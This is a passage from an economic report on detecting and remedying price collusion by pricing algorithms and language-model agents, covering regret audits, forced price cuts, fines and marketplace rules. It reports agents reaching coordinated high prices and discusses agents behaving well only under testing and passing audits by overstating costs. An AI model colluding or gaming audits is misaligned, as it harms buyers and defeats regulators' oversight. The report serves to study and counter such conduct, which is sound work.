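| Lower a competitor's price in a replay | The agent cuts its price by more than would maximise its current profit | It has a fixed rule to match prices |
| Force one agent to cut its price | The others respond so strongly that the cut loses money | They match every price, up or down |
| Replace one competitor | Prices fall | The new competitor just prices more aggressively |
| Withhold competitors' prices | Prices fall | The agent can no longer judge which price is most profitable |

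The forced price cut is the best developed of these tests, but its result depends on how it is run. Tran and Yu held some pairs of trained agents at a high price for eight periods before forcing a 10 per cent cut. The cut was then profitable in all but one of the pairs, even though the other agent matched it in most of them. An investigator should therefore try cuts of several sizes from several starting points.

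Removing an agent's competitors can show that what looks like coordination is only habit. In Tran and Yu's simulated financial market, trained agents earned 15 per cent more than they would have under competition, about as much as a cartel. But each agent traded the same way when it was alone in the market, so the agents cannot have been holding back because of each other.

A test can miss punishment if it withholds data from the agents. When Tran and Yu told trading agents to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, the agents clearly did so if they could see its orders, but if they saw only the total orders in the market, their response was too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that ignores a price cut in a test with poor data may still punish one in a market with a live price feed. A change in price is also an unreliable guide, because the results in the simulations and in Melbourne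 were opposite.

An authority that tests thousands of agents will also get some false positives by chance. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on trading agents that nobody had told to punish, and two came out positive, which is no more than chance would produce.

Many sellers will rent a model that they cannot copy. For these sellers, Tran and Yu suggest either simulating a replica of the market or forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones. Either method would give less precise results than a true copy.

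### Were the prices good replies?

Some agents might behave well only while being tested. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests by hiding how they performed on the road. They add that simulated inputs cover only a fraction of what an agent may face in a real market. They therefore propose auditing the agent's records from the real market to test whether its prices were good responses to the conditions at the time.

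A seller that keeps to a coordinated price gives up the short-run profit it could make by undercutting that price. Economists call this lost profit "regret", and the seller's records will show it.

For example, suppose two sellers offer different products to 1,000 customers. Each customer values each product at between $0 and $1, with all values equally likely, and buys the better deal if either product is worth its price. The competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that two Q-learning programs in this market usually ended up charging 60 and 65 cents. The table shows what the cheaper seller could have earned while its competitor charged 65 cents.

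| Price | Units sold | Profit if cost is 10 cents | Profit if cost is 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 439 | $175.50 | $87.80 |
| 55 cents | 389 | $174.90 | $97.20 |
| **60 cents (actual)** | 339 | $169.40 | $101.60 |
| 65 cents | 289 | $158.80 | $101.10 |

The seller's true cost was 10 cents, so it gave up about $6 by charging 60 cents instead of 50. In general, an auditor looks at all the occasions on which the seller charged some price *p* and finds the alternative price *q* that would have earned the most on those same occasions. The auditor then adds up the missed profit for all the prices the seller used:

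regret = Σ_p max_q (1/T) Σ_(t: p_t = p) [(q − c)·x_t(q) − (p − c)·x_t(p)],

where *T* is the number of rounds, *c* is the seller's cost, and *x_t(q)* is what it would have sold at price *q* in round *t*, with competitors' prices as they were. If regret shrinks towards zero as the records grow, the seller passes.

The audit treats each price separately because sellers often know something about their customers. Hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays, which is no sign of coordination. But in an example by Hartline and colleagues, a seller recognises customers who cannot pay much and charges them 30 cents, while it matches its competitor's coordinated price of 66 cents for everyone else. The seller earns more than it could have by charging all customers any single price, so a simpler audit that only made that comparison would pass it. The price-by-price audit catches the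 seller because it would have earned more by charging 60 cents whenever it charged 66.

The auditor also has to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge. To make this possible, the agent must choose its prices partly at random and record the probability of each. If it charges 50 cents in one round out of 20, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times, to stand in for the rounds when the price was different. The 2024 version required the agent to try every possible price. The 2025 version drops this requirement, and the auditor instead assumes the worst about untried prices, which is that the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it tried, or to every customer if it never tried a lower one. Agents based on language models usually name a single price, but their owners could ask them for several with probabilities, as one of the earlier experiments did.

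### What the audit can miss

The last column of the table shows the audit's most serious weakness. If the seller's cost were 30 cents, 60 cents would have been its best price. An auditor who knows only that the cost is between 10 and 30 cents has to pass the seller, because the audit uses whichever cost makes the seller look best. In Hartline and colleagues' simulation, one program's estimated regret was about $12 per 1,000 customers at its true cost but only $3 at an assumed cost of 30 cents, so it would pass with a limit of $6. They suggest that vendors log the cost each seller enters and that authorities investigate which costs are plausible. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

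Auditing one seller is not enough. A competitor that accepts some regret can lead a program with almost no regret into charging high prices. The program would pass an audit and the competitor would fail, so auditing only the program would miss the problem.

The audit also fails some sellers that are not coordinating. In the earlier model of Melbourne, where the sellers had no understanding, Coles would fail because it could have earned more by undercutting its rival, while the rival would pass. An airline that holds back its last seats for late bookers might also fail, because the audit tests each round's profit separately. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays constant, which is untrue of petrol.

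An agent that prices badly also fails the audit. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that good pricing programs are readily available, so a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also considers it an advantage that the audit catches both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that have learned to retaliate. A forced price cut could then help an authority tell which of the two it has found.

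The amount of data is a practical obstacle. Hartline and colleagues give a formula for how many rounds are enough to reach the right verdict with high probability:

T ≥ 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·P/r)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest price, *r* the regret that the auditor tolerates, α the accepted chance of error and π the smallest probability of any price the agent uses. Take ten possible prices of up to $1, a 5 per cent chance of error and a smallest probability of 10 per cent. If the auditor tolerates regret of 5 cents per customer, 80 million rounds are enough, but the seller in the table, whose regret is 0.6 cents, would pass. Catching it would take about 22 billion rounds. A petrol station that changes its price 20 times a day makes only 7,300 pricing decisions a year.

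Far fewer rounds may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case and the simulation produced useful estimates from a million rounds. But the formal audit adds a margin of error that is large when data are scarce, so an agent with a short record fails even if its prices are competitive. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits busy online markets best. It would also work better against stronger coordination. For example, in the two-seller market that most of the language-model experiments used, an agent that keeps charging the joint-profit price gives up about twelve times as much profit per customer as the seller in the table.

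### Who could get the records

| Method | Records needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Every quote and data field, with times, recipients and withdrawals | Sellers and online marketplaces |
| Screens | Long price histories for all sellers, and their costs | Price boards, marketplaces and data vendors for prices, sellers for costs |
| Replays and forced price cuts | The agent's exact model version, instructions, notes, inputs and random settings | Sellers and model vendors |
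| The audit by Hartline and colleagues | Prices, sales, the probability of each price, and costs | Sellers and pricing software vendors |

Price histories are the easiest to get. Anyone can download Perth's, and the Danish authority could compel concrete makers to hand over invoices. But the OECD considers data one of the main obstacles to screening. Brazil's authority combined public and private databases into a tool for finding rigged bids in government purchasing, and opened its first investigation based on the tool in 2018. Scattered data held back a similar tool in Britain.

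The other records are mostly private. An authority can demand them in an investigation if it has the legal power to do so, which Australia's authority at first did not in the Informed Sources case. Private plaintiffs can usually demand them only after a judge has let their case proceed. A court-appointed monitor, like the one for RealPage, can inspect code under a settlement. Online marketplaces could require sellers to keep records as a condition of using the site, but they may hesitate to investigate the sellers who pay them.

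Hartline and colleagues want the law to require every pricing algorithm to pass their audit. Without such a law, a failed audit in the United States would at most support other evidence of an agreement. The OECD likewise treats screens mainly as a reason to start an investigation and rarely as proof.

Arve and colleagues argue that, under EU law, screens could justify dawn raids, which are surprise inspections of a company's offices. If the company uses a pricing agent, inspectors would need to secure the agent, with its notes and settings, before the next update replaced it. If the company rents its model, they would have to ask the vendor whether it still has the old version.

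## Which remedies would work on AI agents?

Most remedies in the earlier cases took something away from sellers, such as a type of message, a set of data or a place on a platform, but sellers who had learned to coordinate could often keep doing so without it. Pricing agents probably can too, since in most experiments they saw only prices and past results, and pairs of them still charged well above the competitive price. Other remedies make high prices less profitable, by fining sellers or by steering customers to sellers who cut their prices. The evidence from agents favours these remedies, though almost all of it comes from simulations.

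### Offers that buyers can accept

The airline decrees banned fares that nobody could buy, but fares fell only for a while. An online marketplace could apply the same rule to agents by making sellers honour every quote, including quotes to competitors' agents. Buyers would lose little except some advance warning of price increases. The rule would probably do little to stop two or three agents from reaching high prices, since they did so in experiments without such quotes, but it might make coordination harder for larger groups.

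Agents' speed weakens the rule. An airline that tried a weekend fare increase risked at least a day's sales. But suppose an online shop gets one order every ten seconds. Its agent could raise a price for one second, see whether competitors' agents respond, and withdraw the increase if they don't. Nine times out of ten, no order would have come in during that second anyway. The marketplace could make the seller keep the higher price for a day, but that would hurt buyers by preventing price cuts. If the marketplace allowed price cuts at any time, as Germany's noon rule does, the seller could still withdraw the increase at once.

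A marketplace can also delete data fields that buyers don't use, as the decrees did with duplicate footnote designators. The marketplace controls the format of its listings, so it needs no court order, and buyers lose nothing if the field is useless. But useful fields can also carry signals, as American's travel dates allegedly did, and so can prices. For a $20 item, an agent can choose among a hundred prices from $19.50 to $20.49 and use the last two digits as a code. Rounding prices to the nearest 10 cents would leave about ten codes, but it would also prevent price cuts of less than 10 cents and give sellers a common step size, like the 2-cent cuts in Perth.

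Sellers can bargain even when price is their only means of communication. Melbourne's petrol retailers made "offers and counteroffers over profit shares" through their pump prices, according to Byrne. A court could not have banned those messages without banning the prices.

### Slower data for sellers, better data for buyers

Danish concrete makers apparently coordinated using prices that were three months old. Where customers switch quickly, a shorter delay might be enough to disrupt coordination. In the earlier example of five petrol stations, if 12 per cent of customers switch to the cheapest station, a one-cent cut is profitable when rivals take more than about five and a half hours to match it. A one-hour delay in the data would therefore be too short, but a one-day delay could make price cuts worthwhile.

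Amazon did the opposite in September 2013, when it began offering sellers' pricing software automatic notifications of price changes. Research by the economist Musolff, cited by Byrne and colleagues, found that price cycles on Amazon became notably more common afterwards. Cycles are weak evidence of coordination, but the timing suggests that the notifications changed how sellers set prices. A marketplace could delay such notifications while still showing customers the current price.

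Agents charged less in the experiments that hid the rival's price, which supports this remedy. But those agents had no other way to find out the price, whereas real sellers can read a competitor's web page. A marketplace would have to restrict automated reading, which would also hamper comparison sites and buyers' agents. Publishing only average prices has a similar weakness in small markets, since with only two sellers, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own.

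Rules that require data to be delayed or averaged are easier to enforce when the data is private, because a software vendor can control who receives it. RealPage's settlement requires it to use old data for training. Regulators could also make it riskier for competitors to share current data. Byrne and colleagues mention a US Senate bill from 2024 that would presume an agreement when companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices.

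Giving buyers better data has fewer drawbacks. Byrne and colleagues argue that it weakens coordination when customers are quick to switch, because a seller then gains more by undercutting the common price and loses more by leading an increase. But this works only if buyers use the data. No app developer took up the data from the Melbourne settlement, whereas 33 per cent of households had downloaded the app for FuelCheck, the New South Wales price board, by 2023.

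Public price boards have had mixed results, because sellers read them too. Sydney's petrol retailers could follow each other's brief price increases on FuelCheck. The boards might benefit buyers overall if buyers used AI agents, because the agents could check every seller before every order.

### Cutting one seller off from the data

When Coles lost access to Informed Sources, petrol margins in Melbourne went up. The University of Liverpool compares this increase to the one the same retailers achieved by coordinating in Perth. But when Keppo and colleagues hid one agent's past prices from its competitor, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58.

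The theory developed for Melbourne, in which the uninformed seller cannot change its price, can explain both results. In Keppo and colleagues' artificial market, the demand formula implies that the uninformed seller should charge about 1.64 and its rival about 1.55, close to what the agents charged. These prices are above the competitive level but below the 1.80 that the agents charged when both had full data.

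Cutting off one seller may therefore lower prices where sellers coordinate closely, but raise them where they compete. In Melbourne, margins had been close to zero at the bottom of each price cycle, so they had plenty of room to rise. An authority would need to know how strongly sellers were coordinating before choosing this remedy.

The effect also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, the same change lowered the average price only from 2.31 to 2.09, which was still above the price that would have maximised the sellers' joint profit.

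A competition settlement could require a data vendor to stop sharing one seller's prices, but the remaining sellers may find another source for them. By July 2016, Informed Sources was collecting prices by hand at 111 of Coles's 147 Melbourne stations. Software could collect an online shop's prices at very little cost. Cutting off two sellers might work better in theory, but nobody has tried it on petrol retailers or AI agents.

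### Limits on price changes

Evidence from petrol markets counts against limiting how often sellers may change their prices. Perth's retailers had to hold each price for a day, but Byrne and de Roos found that they still learned to coordinate. Germany's noon rule probably raised petrol margins, at least at first. Byrne and colleagues warn that such limits may help sellers settle on a focal point.

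Agents might respond differently, because a limit on how often prices can change would stop them from matching price cuts almost at once. But a daily deadline would also give them a shared schedule for raising prices, and the evidence from Perth suggests that this can matter more than the lost speed.

Experiments haven't settled which remedies would work on AI agents. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods charged less, but they could also no longer see their rival's prices, so either change may explain the result.

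A marketplace could set such a limit in its terms of use, and a legislature could do so for petrol. The limit should apply to all sellers at the same time, because slowing down only one could raise everyone's prices, as Coles's loss of data did in the study by Byrne and colleagues. The limit would also make buyers wait longer for some price cuts, such as markdowns on food about to expire.

### Different models and vendors

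Nobody knows whether the German petrol stations with pricing software shared a vendor, so the case for keeping competitors on different software depends mostly on simulations.

Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging sellers to use different types of software, because their language model and Q-learning program never settled on a common price. But the Q-learning program kept changing its price erratically, and few sellers would choose such a program just to help competition.

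Real competitors are more likely to use language models from different vendors. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models run competing firms and scored how far each pair divided the market between them, from 0 (no sign of it) to 4 (severe). Pairs using the same model averaged 2.98, and mixed pairs averaged 3.22. In Lee's pricing experiments, mixing vendors did not reliably lower prices. The models have probably all learned from similar writing about price wars.

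Differences in agents' aims may matter more than differences between vendors, since a single short-sighted agent was enough to lower prices in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. They suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should consider the goals of the companies' pricing systems.

A vendor could refuse to serve two competitors in the same town. This would stop it from using one seller's private data to price for another, as RealPage allegedly did. But some sellers would have to use worse software, and agents that read public prices could still coordinate.

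### Instructions and fines

An instruction not to collude is the easiest remedy to try. When Keppo and colleagues gave one to a pair of GPT-5-mini agents, the average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1.00. By the demand formula, each seller then earned about a tenth of what it would have at the competitive price. A seller's owner would therefore have a strong reason to delete the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that authorities could check for it.

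Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found instructions much less effective. They compared a written ban with monitored rules backed by fines. In their market, two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and each firm is better at making a different one. To divide the market, each firm concentrates on the product it makes better and leaves the other to its rival. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each set of rules.

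Under the monitored rules, a simple program checked each round for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms could reduce their fines by returning to acceptable behaviour. The agents received a notice of their status and the penalties every round.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitored rules with fines |
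|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, all pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and the GPT-5 Mini pairs scored worse with it. Keppo and colleagues had found that an instruction stopped the same model from charging high prices, so the effect of such instructions seems to depend on the wording or the market.

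The fines worked much better, but not through deterrence alone. The program took action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters coordination if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least the extra profit from coordinating. If coordination earns a firm an extra $100 a round and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least $400.

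The experiment doesn't show that buyers paid less. The program punished concentration and specialisation, and the score measured the same things, so agents could improve their score without lowering their prices. A divided market can even have lower prices than one with normal competition. In the earlier experiment that this one copied, agents often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The price would then be $57.50 under the demand formula, compared with about $63.30 if the firms competed normally.

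Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly. He placed two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same artificial market as most of the earlier experiments and recorded their prices over the last 50 of 300 periods. One version of the instructions told agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged them to experiment and reminded them that lower prices usually increase sales. He then tried three remedies:

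- a warning in the instructions that the market was monitored
- a hidden penalty, which lowered the profit that an agent saw if prices stayed above the competitive level
- a third seller that chose its price at random, centred on the original competitive price of 1.47.

The index below is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price that maximises joint profit. Each row covers seven runs with each version of the instructions.

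| Remedy | Price, told to protect profit | Index | Runs above the competitive price | Price, told to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

The penalty equalled the chance of detection times the seller's accumulated overcharge. Both grew while prices stayed high, so the penalty took only about 5 per cent of profit once prices had come down. The agents never learned the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator.

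Adding a third seller lowered prices most, partly because an extra competitor reduces the competitive price, here to about 1.38. The agents priced even lower. A regulator can make it easier for new sellers to enter, but it would struggle to supply a seller that prices at random. With one model and seven runs per result, the ranking of the remedies is more informative than the exact figures.

Garra's penalty depended on knowing the exact competitive price. Real authorities don't know it, which is why Posner opposed banning tacit coordination. If their estimate were too low, they would punish competitive sellers that have high costs, and if it were too high, agents could coordinate just below it. A real fine would also fall on the agent's owner, perhaps years later, so the agent would not learn from it as Garra's did. A software vendor could subtract expected fines from the profit that the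 agent tries to maximise, but would probably do so only if the law made the vendor or its customers pay.

### Rewarding price cuts

Marketplaces can also make price cuts more profitable, because they influence which sellers buyers see. On Amazon, one seller of each product wins the "buy box", largely because of its current price, and may receive 80 per cent or more of the sales. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studied how a marketplace could use this power against coordination.

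Under the simplest rule, the marketplace shows buyers only the cheapest few sellers. If the sellers compete, they cut their prices to cost to avoid being hidden. Buyers have fewer products to choose from, but they still gain overall if the marketplace shows more than about 37 per cent of sellers.

If the sellers coordinate perfectly, the rule harms buyers instead. All the sellers charge the same price, the marketplace chooses at random which sellers to show, and each gets its share of sales over time. The price falls a little, but not enough to make up for buyers having less choice. The table shows how these results apply to the artificial market with two sellers. The buyer's gain is the average benefit to a potential customer, in the same units as the price.

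| | Both sellers shown | Only the cheaper seller shown |
|---|---|---|
| Price if sellers compete | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Buyer's gain if sellers compete | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Price if sellers coordinate fully | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Buyer's gain if sellers coordinate fully | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The rule makes coordination harder to sustain. In this market, it raises the minimum discount factor that sellers need from 0.39 to 0.50. But agents that change prices every few seconds barely discount the next period, so they would easily meet either threshold.

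Johnson and colleagues therefore propose a stronger rule that takes past prices into account. A seller that cuts its price gets extra customers in later periods too, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose two sellers charge 1.80, one cuts its price to 1.70, and the margin is 0.10. The marketplace keeps favouring the seller that cut first even if the other drops to 1.65. The rival would have to charge less than 1.60 to take its place. This makes punishing a price cut much more expensive, and in theory coordination breaks down however patient the sellers are.

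Simulations with Q-learning programs broadly supported this. The simple rule lowered prices, but not always enough to make up for the lost choice, especially when the programs gave future profits a high weight. When buyers gained, the gain was sometimes more than 35 per cent. The rule that rewards past price cuts lowered prices further, and buyers sometimes gained more than 75 per cent.

In the published version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) add that a marketplace may need to treat sellers unequally to achieve these gains. Otherwise, the programs may take turns serving customers and split the profits. Language-model agents may respond differently from Q-learning programs. Lee's Gemini agents, for example, mostly stopped reacting to their rivals, so they might lose their customers without lowering their prices.

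Favouring past price cutters can also shut out newcomers. In the example above, a new seller charging 1.65 would be cheaper than the favoured seller but would get less exposure.

The marketplace may have little reason to adopt these rules. If showing only the cheaper seller lowered the price from 1.92 to 1.00 in the two-seller market, the number of sales would rise by about 35 per cent but their total value would fall by 30 per cent. A marketplace that charges a fixed fee per sale would earn more, while one that takes a percentage would earn less. A regulator might therefore have to require the rule and check that the marketplace doesn't use it to favour its own products.

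### Choosing a remedy

An online marketplace has the most options because it controls the listings, the price notifications and which sellers buyers see. Rewarding price cuts while delaying price notifications to sellers looks most promising there. The delay makes sense even if some sellers find a way around it, since buyers don't need those notifications.

Petrol markets have no such gatekeeper, although a popular price app could come close by recommending stations that had cut their prices. Without one, getting more drivers to compare prices is safer than limiting price changes or cutting off one retailer, both of which have probably raised margins. Where competitors share a software vendor, regulators should first stop the vendor from pooling their private data, which is easier to verify than whether an agent follows an instruction.

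| Remedy | Evidence from human markets | Evidence from agents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only offers that buyers can accept | Airline fares fell, then recovered | Not tested directly, but agents reached high prices without other offers | Agents test increases for a second at almost no cost |
| Remove fields that buyers don't use | Airlines lost their codes, and American allegedly used travel dates instead | Not tested | Useful fields and prices carry the signals |
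| Delay or average the data | Three-month-old prices were recent enough in Denmark | Prices fell when agents could not see their rival's | Sellers collect current prices themselves |
| Give buyers the data | Mixed, better where buyers used the data | Not tested with buyers' agents | Sellers use the data to follow each other |
| Cut one seller off | Margins rose in Melbourne | Prices fell from 1.80 to 1.58, or from 2.31 to 2.09 | Prices rise if sellers were competing |
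| Limit price changes | Perth's retailers coordinated, and German petrol margins probably rose | No clean test | A shared schedule helps sellers coordinate |
| Keep rivals on different models or vendors | No direct evidence | Different vendors made little difference, different types of program made more | Agents coordinate through public prices |
| Tell agents not to collude | No close equivalent | Results ranged from prices near cost to almost no effect | Owners delete the instruction |
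| Fine sellers for signs of coordination | No close equivalent for purely tacit coordination | Severe market division fell from 50% to 6% of runs, and a hidden penalty brought prices close to competitive | Nobody knows the competitive price |
| Steer buyers to price cutters | Amazon's buy box is similar, but its effect on coordination is unclear | Large gains for buyers in some Q-learning simulations | Less choice, and a marketplace that profits from high prices |
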